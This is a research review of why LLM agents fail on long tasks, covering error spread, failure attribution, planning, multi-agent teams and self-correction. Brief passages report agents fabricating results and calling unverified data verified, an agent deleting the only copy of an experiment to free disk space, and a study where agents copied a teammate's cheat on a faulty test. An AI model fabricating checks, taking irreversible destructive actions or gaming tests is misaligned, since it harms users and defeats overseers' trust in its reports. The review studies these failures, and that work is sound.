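Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, labelled 1,184 failed runs by agents working at a computer's command line. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people checked and finalized each one. The labels mark the decisive error, the point of no return (after which the agent never got back on track), and the first visible sign of trouble. The median run lasted 27 steps. In half of the runs, the agent had made the decisive error by step 7 and passed the point of no return by about step 12, but the first visible sign came at around step 16.

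In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository's folder failed without an error message, so GPT-5 continued as if it had worked and built the whole site in the wrong folder. The mistake became apparent only at step 23, when GPT-5 tried to save the work and got a message that it was not in a repository.

Wang and colleagues found a similar delay in 95 failed runs, 88 of them from Who&When. In the Who&When runs, the error occurred a median of 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible a median of 67% of the run later. In 42% of all 95 runs, the agent had the information it needed but made a wrong decision. In 26%, it made up a fact, a result or a check, and in 11% it misread or dropped something it had seen.

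In 40 of the 88 runs, these origins matched the decisive steps that the Who&When experts chose. Wang and colleagues put the origin earlier in 37 runs and later in 11. When they put it earlier, the agent's plan usually already contained a false assumption, which the agent then acted on at the decisive step. Where an annotator places the start of an error therefore depends partly on whether they are looking for the first false assumption or for the step whose correction would have saved the run.

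Rahman and colleagues measured how errors spread from one step to the next. The table shows how often a step was wrong.

| Previous step | Software repair | Other command-line tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 40.4% | 58.1% |

A step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a correct one. Some of this difference may come from hard tasks, which produce many errors whether or not one error leads to another.

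If the chance of a wrong step depended only on whether the previous step was wrong, a string of wrong steps would last an average of 1.7 steps in software repair (1/(1 − 0.404)) and 2.4 in the other tasks. Even strings this short can do lasting damage, because later steps can be correct in themselves but rely on a false result. In 84% of the failed runs, the last step looked correct on its own.

### Evidence that agents did not use

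Wang and colleagues found that in 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the failure became visible. In 32 of those 68 runs, the evidence was already there when the agent made the error. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven runs. In 60 runs (88% of the 68), an agent received the evidence but did nothing about it. No agent mentioned it in 41 of these, and in the other 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms it was checking as verified.

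An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and agents responded to trouble in 34, usually with a new plan or another attempt. None of these responses removed the error completely, and only four removed part of it. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the same false belief, so it later returned to the same loop in a different form.

These figures cannot show how often agents correct their errors, because Wang and colleagues read only failed runs. If an agent had used the evidence to correct its error, the run would probably have succeeded and been left out of the sample.

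Zhao and colleagues also read 610 successful runs and found errors in 71% of them. Signs of trouble appeared about equally often in successful runs (74%) and failed ones (72%). Agents responded to at least one sign in 92% of the successful runs, but did so before the point of no return in 37% of the failed ones. The successful agents may have had easier problems to fix, so the gap does not prove that responding more often would rescue the failed runs.

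Recovery depends heavily on the kind of task. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues read, agents that made a mistake still completed 72% of software repair tasks but only 19% of the other command-line tasks. The researchers attribute the difference to feedback such as failing software tests, which an airline's agent does not get when it books the wrong flight.

A reader who knows how a run ended can also spot a warning more easily than the agent could at the time. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 only the beginning of each run and asked whether the run had passed the point of no return. The model was right in 82% of the cases it flagged, but it identified at most 28.8% of the runs that had passed that point. Given only the task's name, without its requirements, it identified 18.2%.

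Reading successful runs can also reveal harm that the score misses. In one run, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. The test still scored the task as solved. Rahman and colleagues audited all their runs and flagged 65 unsafe actions, three quarters of them irreversible.

### Answers that no agent wrote

Some failures came from the software around the agents. Who&When includes 58 runs of Magentic-One, a team of agents in which an orchestrator directs the others. In 26 of these runs (45%), the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator, and the rejection ended the agents' work. In 25 of the 26, the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

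The Who&When experts blamed the orchestrator for 4 of these 25 failures and another agent, usually the one that browses the web, for the other 21. They may have been right that the browsing agent made a mistake earlier, but a developer who relied on their labels would work on that agent and leave the crash unfixed.

This is the most reliable result in the November study because it does not depend on interpretation. Wang and colleagues searched the text of all 184 records for the crash and found it in none of the 126 runs by other systems.

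### The same symptom from different errors

In 2025, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced MAST, a widely used classification of failures in multi-agent systems. It has 14 types of failure in three groups: system design, coordination between agents, and verification. Annotators agreed closely on the labels, with a kappa of 0.88. Wang and colleagues applied MAST to their 95 runs and gave each run an average of about three labels. The table shows the most common labels.

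| Type of failure | Group | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Disobeys the task's instructions | Design | 49 |
| Repeats steps | Design | 33 |
| Acts against its own reasoning | Coordination | 43 |
| Drifts away from the task | Coordination | 15 |
| Verifies too little or not at all | Verification | 44 |
| Verifies incorrectly | Verification | 44 |
| Stops too early | Verification | 22 |

The labels describe how a run failed, but not what a developer should fix. In the 44 runs with incorrect verification, the first error was a wrong decision in 16, a fabrication in 16, a garbled handover between agents in 6, a misread result in 4 and a faulty task description in 2. If an agent made up a refund policy, the verifier should have asked for its source. If one agent passed on the wrong request, the verifier should have compared it with the customer's own words.

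The most common mistakes may also result from rarer ones. In Rahman and colleagues' runs, faulty actions such as invalid commands made up 45% of all mistakes, but only 35% of these actions were new errors, and the rest followed from earlier ones. By comparison, 69% of reasoning mistakes were new. Language models classified the mistakes, and two of them agreed only moderately on which errors were new (κ = 0.64). They agreed about as well on ten broad families of mistake (0.66), but poorly on the 88 detailed types (0.30).

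Agents that work together can also fail to correct one another. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, a 2026 paper, reports that agents in a discussion may not change their final answer even after receiving a correction or new evidence. It concludes that this failure to correct, rather than the first mistake, is often the main problem.

### Can a model find the error?

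Because human annotation is slow, Zhang and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o could name the agent and the decisive step. It named the agent more accurately when it read the whole record at once, but found the step more accurately when it read one step at a time. On the longest records, with 93 to 130 steps, it almost never found the right step. The table compares these first results with later ones on Who&When.

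| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, whole record (2025) | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time (2025) | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Comparison of repeated runs (2025) | 57.6% | 29.4% |
| GLM-5.2, whole record (2026) | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| GLM-5.2 with DeFA (2026) | 72.3% | 52.7% |

The GPT-4o figures average four test conditions, so they are not exactly comparable with the others. The third row comes from *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025), which runs a task repeatedly and looks for actions typical of the failures. The last two rows come from *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), whose method maps which steps used the results of earlier steps, then traces suspicious steps forwards and backwards through this map. In one run, an agent retrieved a correct film ranking, but another agent misread it and left out a film, so the final count was five instead of six.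 DeFA correctly identified the misreading as the source of the error.

Most of the progress came from better methods, since GLM-5.2 without DeFA found the faulty step only 17.9% of the time. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) also found no consistent gain from larger models when they were simply asked for the faulty step. Rahman and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on longer runs. The best found the first mistake in only 27% of the software runs and 32% of the other command-line runs. A small model that the researchers trained on their labels did better.

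This weakens the evidence from Wang and colleagues, because Claude made all their annotations. They report checking by hand only the 11 runs where Claude placed the origin later than the experts' decisive step. Claude's origin was within one step of the experts' decisive step in 59% of the Who&When runs, but in only 45% of the long Magentic-One runs. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that model judges could disagree about why a run had failed even with the same inputs and definitions. Figures for the whole sample are probably more reliable than the label on any one run, provided Claude's mistakes are not all in the same direction. For example, if Claude tended to see warnings that a person would consider too vague, the 72% would be too high.

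Researchers can avoid uncertain labels by creating the errors themselves. To build Who&When Pro, its developers took successful runs, inserted one error into each, and kept those that then failed. The dataset contains 12,326 failures, according to *ReCast* (2026). On 300 of these runs, Deng and colleagues' method found the step with the inserted error up to 80% of the time.

But a program can spot some inserted errors without tracing how the run failed. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple program to score each step by its words, without comparing it with other steps. In two of the eight text-based systems in Who&When Pro, it found 95 to 100% of the errors. In one of these systems, the agent's written reasoning also stopped after the inserted error. Models trained on that system's labels scored almost 100%, but lost 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao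 added reasoning after the error. Models without this training lost at most nine. A high score on inserted errors therefore does not show that a model can trace an error that arose naturally.

### Tasks lengthened in stages

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, made tasks longer in stages and then examined the failures. Their benchmark, HORIZON, measures a task by the smallest number of actions that could complete it, so an agent's wasted steps do not count. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200, for example, takes eight. The researchers lengthened some tasks by inserting necessary steps, such as permission checks, and others by joining several tasks together. For joined tasks,

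minimum length = sum of the separate minimum lengths + any actions needed to coordinate them

GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet attempted more than 700 tasks that involved websites, operating systems, databases or a simulated robot. As the number of subtasks grew, success fell slowly, then sharply. The sharp drop came after very few added subtasks in the website and robot tasks, and after more in the operating system and database tasks.

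A success rate that falls slowly at first and then sharply does not fit the p^n model. If every added subtask had the same chance of success, the largest falls in percentage points would come first. The risk of error at each step may have risen as the task grew, as it did in the arithmetic chains, or the added subtasks may have been harder than the original ones.

A model judge sorted the failures into seven categories. It attributed about 72.5% to problems that arise as the agent works, such as misunderstood instructions, poor plans and the build-up of earlier errors. It attributed the other 27.5% to limits of the agent's design, namely insufficient memory, forgotten constraints and false assumptions. This split is debatable, because false assumptions also arise as the agent works. Zhao and colleagues used different categories and traced 31% of decisive errors to false premises alone.

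The HORIZON labels are also less certain than the percentages suggest. On 40 failed runs, kappa was 0.61 between two experts and 0.84 between the model judge and one person. So the judge may have matched one person's reading of the categories, which another expert would not fully share. The researchers conclude that stronger models alone are unlikely to solve the problem and that agents need better planning and memory. But they tested only two models, neither among today's strongest. The Who&When runs are older still, and many used a 2024 version of GPT-4o.

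### From a plausible origin to a cause

A failure may not have a single cause. Wang and colleagues found a second, independent error that contributed to the failure in 34 of their 95 runs. If two errors are each enough to ruin a task, the run will still fail when only one is corrected. Rahman and colleagues found that trouble built up gradually in about 43% of failed runs, with no single turning point.

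The same uncertainty applies to the proposed remedies, since Wang and colleagues did not run the agents with any of them. They judged that an independent checker reading the unused evidence could have caught the error in 74% of their runs, and that restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so a restored agent would have repeated it.

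A direct test is to correct the suspected error and run the agent again from that point, as a system called AgentDebug does. One success after a correction proves little, though, because the agent might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. A fair test needs repeated runs with and without the correction:

effect of the error = success rate with the step corrected − success rate when the agent redoes the step itself

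Suppose an airline's agent searched for flights on the wrong date and the booking failed. If the agent succeeds in nine of ten new runs when given the right date, but in only five of ten when it chooses the date itself, correcting the date raises the success rate by about 40 percentage points. If it succeeds in nine of ten either way, the wrong date may still have caused the original failure, but as a chance error that the agent rarely makes.

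## Experiments on planning and dividing tasks

Many failed runs start with a false assumption in the agent's plan, so a different way of planning might prevent them. Researchers test this by giving the same tasks to agents that plan in different ways. The table compares five designs, using the example of the traveller who wants a Friday flight, a window seat and a refund.

| Design | How it works | Error it should prevent | Error it can add |
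|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | The model chooses an action, reads the result and then chooses the next | Following a plan that no longer fits the facts | Giving up the old seat before checking that the Friday flight has a window seat |
| Planning first | The model lists the steps before it acts | Overlooking that the seat depends on the flight | Relying on a false assumption, such as that the ticket can be changed |
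| Replanning | The model revises its plan after a failure or at regular intervals | Continuing with a plan that has failed | Switching back and forth between plans |
| Conventional planner | The model translates the request into a formal language, and a planning program finds the steps | Taking steps in an order that cannot work | Solving the wrong problem, because the translation left out the window seat |
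| Several agents | Agents divide the subtasks among themselves | Overloading one agent with every detail | Losing one of the traveller's wishes in a handover |

An agent can combine these designs, for example by planning first and replanning when a step fails.

### Early methods

ReAct (2022) alternates written thoughts and actions, one step at a time, and Yao and colleagues credited its gains to this alternation. Experiments in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) contradict that explanation. On AlfWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation, success depended mainly on how closely the worked examples in the prompt resembled the task. Even trivial changes to the examples, such as replacing words with synonyms, affected the results.

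*ADaPT* (2023) introduced a method that plans only when necessary. The agent first attempts the whole task. If it fails, a planner splits the task into subtasks, then does the same to any subtask that fails. This raised success rates by up to 28 percentage points on AlfWorld, 27 on a shopping test and 33 on a crafting game. But the method needs some sign of failure before it splits a task, and an airline search for the wrong date gives none.

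### A separate planner

Erdogan, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Plan-and-Act*, used one model, the planner, to write a plan and another, the executor, to carry it out on web pages. Both were copies of Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers trained the planner on plans that a language model worked out from successful runs, and on thousands of artificial plans modelled on those. The table shows success rates on 165 web tasks.

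| Planner | Untrained executor | Trained executor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 37.0% |
| Untrained | 14.2% | 23.6% |
| Trained | 29.6% | 43.6% |
| Trained, with a new plan after every action | 44.2% | 53.9% |

The untrained planner helped the untrained executor but made the trained one perform much worse than it did with no planner. Erdogan and colleagues think the plans did not suit the websites and disrupted an executor that could already do the tasks without them.

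Replanning helped because some facts emerge only during the task. For example, one request was to follow the top contributor to a software project, whose name could be added to the plan only after the executor had opened the list of contributors. The trained system's success rate rose further, to 57.6%, when both models first reasoned in writing.

The gain from a trained planner without replanning is less certain. The difference between 37.0% and 43.6% is only 11 tasks. The planner was also trained on 5,000 extra examples aimed at weaknesses the researchers had found in earlier tests, so some of the improvement may come from that training rather than from separating planning from action.

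### How often to plan

A new plan after every action is expensive, and it can make an agent indecisive. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, propose that an agent should replan only if the expected benefit is greater than the cost, which has three parts:

cost of planning = cost of the extra text + cost of the delay + cost of instability

The researchers write the harm from instability as c × f × (1 − Q), where f is how often the agent plans, Q is the average quality of its plans and c is a constant. Frequent planning therefore does the most harm when the plans are poor. They use this formula to explain the problem and do not calculate it during training.

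Llama-3.3-70B, without further training, was tested as an agent in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and in a maze-like network that it could see only in part. The agent either never planned, planned at every step, or planned every two, four, eight or more steps, with 100 runs in each environment. In both environments, it did best when it planned at intermediate intervals. In the network, it backtracked most often when it planned at every step. Tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash and a text adventure showed the same general pattern, although the best interval varied.

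When told to plan only when necessary, the model often planned either every time or not at all. The researchers therefore trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 1,024 games in which a larger model had planned at varying intervals, and then used reinforcement learning with a penalty for long plans. The small model slightly outscored the 70B model without this training (0.387 to 0.379) and wrote 85% less text. When trained by reinforcement learning without the example games, the agent did worse with planning than without it.

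These results seem to conflict with Plan-and-Act, where replanning after every action worked well. Plan quality may explain the difference, since Erdogan and colleagues had trained their planner for the task. They also compared replanning after every action only with never replanning, so replanning less often might have worked better.

### A pause to think during a conversation

In 2025, Anthropic tested a simple way to let a customer-service agent plan partway through a conversation. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a "think" tool, which the model can call to write down a thought. Each call adds the thought to the record, which the model reads before its next action. The programmer Simon Willison points out in *The "think" tool* that the tool does nothing else. According to the definition given to the model, the tool "will not obtain new information or change the database".

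Claude's success rate on the airline tasks of τ-bench rose from 37.0% to 57.0% when it had both the tool and a prompt with examples of how to reason about airline requests. On the retail tasks, the tool alone raised the rate from 78.3% to 81.2%. The improvements held up to pass^5, so the agent also became more consistent across repeated attempts at the same task.

It is unclear how much of the airline gain came from the tool, because Anthropic did not report a test of the longer prompt without the tool, and the tool without that prompt helped much less. The tool alone did about as well as extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before replying. The airline test is also small, and nearly half of its tasks contained errors.

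Anthropic's "think" tool is most useful when an agent has to check another tool's result against detailed rules before acting, as when a fare lookup shows that the traveller has a basic economy ticket. Anthropic found no benefit when a task needed only one tool call or several independent calls, or when the instructions were simple and Claude already followed them well. Anthropic has since improved extended thinking and now recommends it over the "think" tool in most cases.

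### Can language models plan?

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, argue that language models can propose plans but cannot guarantee that they work. In their view, a model recalls something close to the plans in its training text. That is enough to list what a wedding needs, but not to ensure that one step does not undo another. A plan to cancel the old flight, book a new one and choose a seat can read well and still leave the traveller without a window seat.

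One proposal is for a language model to generate plans and for separate programs to check them. If a plan fails a check, the model receives the criticism and generates another. Any plan that passes is correct in the respects the programs check, but the model may never generate one that passes.

Kambhampati and colleagues drew some of their evidence from PlanBench, a set of planning puzzles. In early tests, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans worked. In one set of 600 puzzles about stacking blocks, the best model, Claude 3 Opus, solved 59.3% without a worked example. When the researchers disguised the names of the objects and actions, no model solved more than one puzzle without an example. Such changes don't affect a conventional planner, which uses only the rules, so they concluded that the models were probably recalling plans rather than working them out.

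Results on TravelPlanner, a more realistic test, seemed to support them. The agent must plan a trip of three to seven days using databases of flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions. *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) describes both hard requirements, such as a budget, and common-sense ones, such as varied meals. The main score, which *ATLAS* (2025) calls the final pass rate, counts only plans that meet every requirement. According to *TREK* (2026), the original GPT-4-Turbo agent scored 0.6%.

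Models have since improved a lot. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested them on 360 new puzzles of eight kinds, many far harder than PlanBench's. PlanBench's block puzzles have at most 5 blocks and need at most 16 moves, while the new ones have up to 477 blocks and can need more than 1,000 moves. The models worked without tools. Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner that won a category of the 2023 International Planning Competition, had 30 minutes for each puzzle. The table shows how many of the 360 puzzles each solved.

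| | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

These results refute the claim that language models cannot plan, at least for puzzles with precise rules. They also weaken the explanation that the models rely on recall. Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognized four of the eight kinds of puzzle despite the random names, so familiarity may have helped there. But on the four kinds it never recognized, it solved only seven fewer puzzles in total when the names were random.

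The argument about guarantees still holds, because a conventional planner that cannot solve a puzzle returns no plan, whereas a language model may return a wrong one. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the puzzles with ordinary names, and the conventional planner Scorpion Maidu failed on 126, but the researchers needed a checking program to tell which of Gemini's plans were valid. The planner also runs on a single processor core and often finishes in seconds, while the models need far more computing power. Neither was better on every kind of puzzle. Gemini solved 44 of 45 puzzles of one kind, compared with the planner's 23, but only 16 of another kind, compared with 31.

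Progress on TravelPlanner supports the proposal to build a system around the model. *TriFlow* (2025) uses GPT-4o and reports a final pass rate of 91.1% on 180 tasks, and 80% on the hardest of them. GPT-4o is not much newer than GPT-4-Turbo, so most of the improvement probably comes from the system, which gathers facts, drafts a plan and revises it up to eight times.

A conversation also has requirements that a checking program cannot verify. An airline could write a program that blocks any plan to cancel a ticket before the agent has found a replacement with a window seat. But if the traveller asks for a refund of the fee they paid "last time" and the agent misunderstands which fee they mean, the program would approve a plan to refund the wrong one.

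### One agent or several

Dividing a task lets each agent focus on its own part, but the agents then have to share what they know. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately, and the system combines their answers without comparing them. In a centralized team, an orchestrator hands out subtasks and checks the results. In a decentralized team, the agents debate with one another. A hybrid team has an orchestrator, and its agents can also talk to one another.

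The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The strongest included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Single agents and teams had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget. The table shows average success rates for single agents and centralized teams.

| Task | One agent | Centralized team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% |
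| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 50.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% |
| Crafting in a Minecraft-like game | 56.8% | 28.2% |

Teams did best on financial analysis because its parts are largely independent. One agent can read company filings while another reads the news. In the crafting game, each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although every agent could already see the inventory, and used much of its budget on messages. Independent agents did worst in this game, with a success rate of 17.0%.

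Across all six tests and all four kinds of team, the average change from using several agents was −0.3%. Decentralized teams did slightly better than single agents on web research (34.7%) and office tasks (66.4%). The software and command-line results are less certain because each comes from only 20 tasks per model and design.

Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This threshold is a rough guide at best. Decentralized teams outperformed a single agent that already completed 62.9% of the office tasks, while centralized teams did worse than a single agent on command-line tasks, where the single agent's success rate was well below 45%. The effect also lost statistical significance when the researchers allowed for similarities between results from the same test.

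They also measured how teams amplify errors. Their main measure was 1 for a single agent, 4.4 for centralized teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams, 7.8 for decentralized teams and 17.2 for independent agents. This does not mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often. The measure estimates, from the text the agents write, how much extra work comes from failures of coordination. A simpler measure is

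task-level amplification = team's failure rate / single agent's failure rate

The researchers put this at only about 1.1 to 1.3. Across all six tests, single agents succeeded 46.6% of the time, centralized teams 46.3% and independent agents 37.0%. The larger measure also did not significantly predict success by itself after the researchers controlled for other differences between the designs.

Checking by other agents seems to catch some mistakes. Single agents left out information they needed in 16 to 25% of cases, compared with 8.3% for centralized teams. But coordination also adds mistakes, which occurred in 1.8% of cases for centralized teams and 12.4% for hybrid ones. A planner and an executor can also interpret the same screen differently. The design in *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares their interpretations before the executor acts and, if these conflict,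 has both look again without assuming that either is right.

Agents can also copy bad behaviour from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming tasks with a faulty test that only cheating could pass. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. In most of the experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat.

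### A million steps by voting

Independent agents did badly in the tests by Kim and colleagues partly because nothing compared their answers. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) ran many model calls on the same small step and chose the answer by vote. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1), and MAKER made every one correctly. In earlier tests, single models usually failed with more than five disks (31 moves) or six (63 moves).

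MAKER used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning. Each call received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The system kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. Suppose each call is right with probability p and all the wrong calls give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. The chance that the right answer wins is then

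p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

MAKER used k = 3. If each call has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, voting reduces the error rate to about one in a billion per step. The chance of a perfect million-step run is then about 99.9%, compared with practically zero without voting. The lead k needed for a given chance of success grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks need few extra votes per step.

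The formula works only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one. If p is 40%, requiring a three-vote lead lowers the chance of choosing correctly to 23%. The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but in the full run, the first two votes on a step were both wrong more often than chance would predict, and one step took 18 rounds of voting. MAKER reduced the number of shared errors by discarding answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because these often came from a model whose reasoning had gone wrong.

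MAKER's success depended on knowing in advance how to divide the task. The researchers supplied the strategy and defined a step as one move. Each position contained everything the next call needed, so the model never had to read a long history, and its error rate did not rise as the puzzle grew. Each step also had a single right answer, so the system could count votes by looking for exact matches. The result therefore shows that models can carry out a known plan with extreme accuracy, but it does not show that they can find one. Sinha and colleagues also supplied the plan in their running-total experiment, but one model worked through a growing history, and its accuracy fell.

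An airline request rarely comes with such a plan. If the agent never lists the refund as a subtask, voting on the other subtasks will not add it. If most calls return the wrong fee for "last time", voting will select that fee. Voting also takes more attempts when each step is larger, because separate attempts are less likely to match exactly. Meyerson and colleagues have begun to let agents propose and vote on ways to divide a task, with promising early results on multiplying large numbers.

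### When planning helps

Planning before acting helps most when an early action limits later ones and the agent can get the facts it needs in advance. The traveller's flight and seat meet both conditions, so one agent should plan them together and check for a window seat before it changes the booking. A second agent could handle the refund, which does not depend on the new flight, but a request this short may not justify the extra messages.

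An agent without special training in planning probably does better if it replans when a result contradicts the plan rather than after every step. For example, it needs a new plan if the airline's records show that the ticket cannot be changed, but not if a flight search succeeds. Voting is most useful just before an irreversible action, such as a cancellation, provided that the agent has understood which booking the traveller means.

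This advice rests largely on experiments with games, puzzles, web pages and office tasks. Of these, only Anthropic's test of the "think" tool measured planning in conversations with a simulated customer, and it used a single model from early 2025. Agents also have to notice that something has gone wrong before they can replan, and in many failed runs they did not.

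## Experiments on feedback and self-correction

In most of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues read, the trajectory already contained evidence against the error, but the agents rarely acted on it. One remedy is to check the agent's work and have it try again with the feedback. Some kinds of feedback give the agent more new information than others.

| Source of feedback | What it adds | Airline example | Main weakness |
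|---|---|---|---|
| The model rereads its own work | More reasoning, but no new facts | The agent rereads its reply before sending it | It may misread "pending review" as "paid" again |
| Another model | A different reading of the same facts | A second model compares the reply with the log of tool calls | It may make the same mistake |
| A tool result or program test | Facts about the outcome | The agent looks up the booking after changing it | It covers only what someone thought to check |
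| A person's reply | What the person wants | The traveller names the fee to refund | It takes time, and the person may not notice an error |

Anthropic's "think" tool belongs in the first row, as does voting among copies of one model.

### Retrying until a verifier accepts

A verifier is anything that judges whether a result is correct. Suppose an agent attempts a task and starts again whenever the verifier rejects the result. Let p be the chance that an attempt is right, a the chance that the verifier accepts a right answer, and b the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Each attempt is right and accepted with probability pa, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)b. The loop stops only in these two cases, so

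chance that an accepted answer is right = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

average number of attempts = 1 / (pa + (1 − p)b)

The table uses p = 70% and a = 90%.

| Wrong answers accepted (b) | Accepted answers that are right | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97.7% | 1.6 |
| 30% | 87.5% | 1.4 |
| 90% | 70% | 1.1 |

In the last row, the verifier accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so retrying doesn't help. The gain depends on the ratio a/b, which multiplies the odds that an answer is right. When b is 30%, the ratio is 3, so the odds rise from 7:3 to 7:1.

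Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that when a model retries until an answer passes a check, wrong answers that pass limit its accuracy, however much computing is used. When they counted the harm from those answers, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

Retrying is most dangerous on tasks the agent cannot do (p = 0), because every accepted answer is wrong. If each wrong answer has a 30% chance of being accepted (b = 30%), an agent that makes up to ten attempts at such a task has a 97% chance of having a wrong answer accepted.

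The formula also assumes that attempts are independent. In *Evaluating Self-Correcting Vision Agents Through Quantitative and Qualitative Metrics* (2026), agents that work with images completed about 62% of tasks on the first attempt. If attempts were independent, they would have completed 86% by the second and 95% by the third, but they completed only about 70% and 75%. Some tasks may have been too hard, but after the third attempt, the agents' new plans also mostly reused earlier tool calls with small changes.

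Seeing a failed attempt can make a model more likely to repeat it. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), small models that saw their own faulty program often wrote nearly the same program again. Asking them to reflect on the failure before retrying reduced the near-copies by about a third. But the smallest model still scored 6.1 points lower with reflection than when it started over without seeing the old program.

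The loop ends with a wrong answer if the verifier accepts an agent's error. If the verifier rejects the error but the agent keeps repeating it, the loop never ends unless the harness limits the number of attempts. The harness also needs a fallback when it reaches that limit, such as passing the case to a person.

### Early methods and the dispute over self-correction

*Self-Refine* (2023) had one model write an answer, criticize it and revise it, using a separate prompt for each step and no further training. In *Reflexion* (2023), the agent received a signal of success or failure from its environment, wrote a short lesson and read that lesson on its next attempt. Success on AlfWorld's household tasks rose by 22 percentage points over 12 rounds. The paper also reports gains of 20% on questions that require several facts and up to 11% on programming tasks.

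*Reflexion* used outside information about whether an attempt had worked. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested models without such information and found that they struggled to correct their reasoning and sometimes became less accurate. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) reports that Huang and colleagues also showed that earlier gains often came from using the correct answer to decide when to stop. Stopping as soon as a model is right prevents it from changing a right answer to a wrong one.

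Suppose that revision repairs a share c of wrong answers and spoils a share d of right ones. Then

accuracy after revision = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)c

Suppose a model's first answer is right with probability p, and revision fixes a wrong answer with probability c and makes a right answer wrong with probability d. Revision helps only if (1 − p)c is greater than pd. For a model that is right 70% of the time, c must be more than 2.3 times d. At 90%, c must be more than nine times d, so self-correction has to become more selective as models improve.

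*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) compared self-checking with a sound checker, a program whose verdicts are always correct. On puzzles and planning problems, GPT-4 did much worse when it criticized its own answers and much better with the sound checker. Telling it to try again after a rejection, without explaining the error, kept most of the gain, so the correct verdict mattered more than the explanation. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) argues, in contrast, that models can correct their own answers without outside feedback.

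### Reflection against repeated sampling

Reflection also makes a model write more text, which can improve accuracy by itself. Mirzaei therefore compared seven methods with simply answering each question several times and keeping the most common answer, which took the same amount of computation. The tests used 150 questions from each of two maths benchmarks and open models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

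None of the 36 comparisons showed a reliable advantage over repeated sampling, and ten showed a reliable disadvantage. In all ten, the model had inspected its own output. Even for the largest model, *Self-Refine* and a version of *Reflexion* that always retried scored 3.6 to 10.1 points below repeated sampling.

In one test, each model wrote eight answers and then chose the best. Picking the most common of the eight instead scored 8.0 and 11.3 points higher on the two benchmarks for the smallest model, but only 2.0 and 1.3 points higher for the largest, a difference that could be due to chance. Larger models may therefore be better judges of their own work, but the study included none of today's leading models.

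The ordinary version of *Reflexion* retries only when the model labels its own answer wrong. The smallest model labeled all its answers correct, so it never retried. In the retry formula, a and b were both 1.

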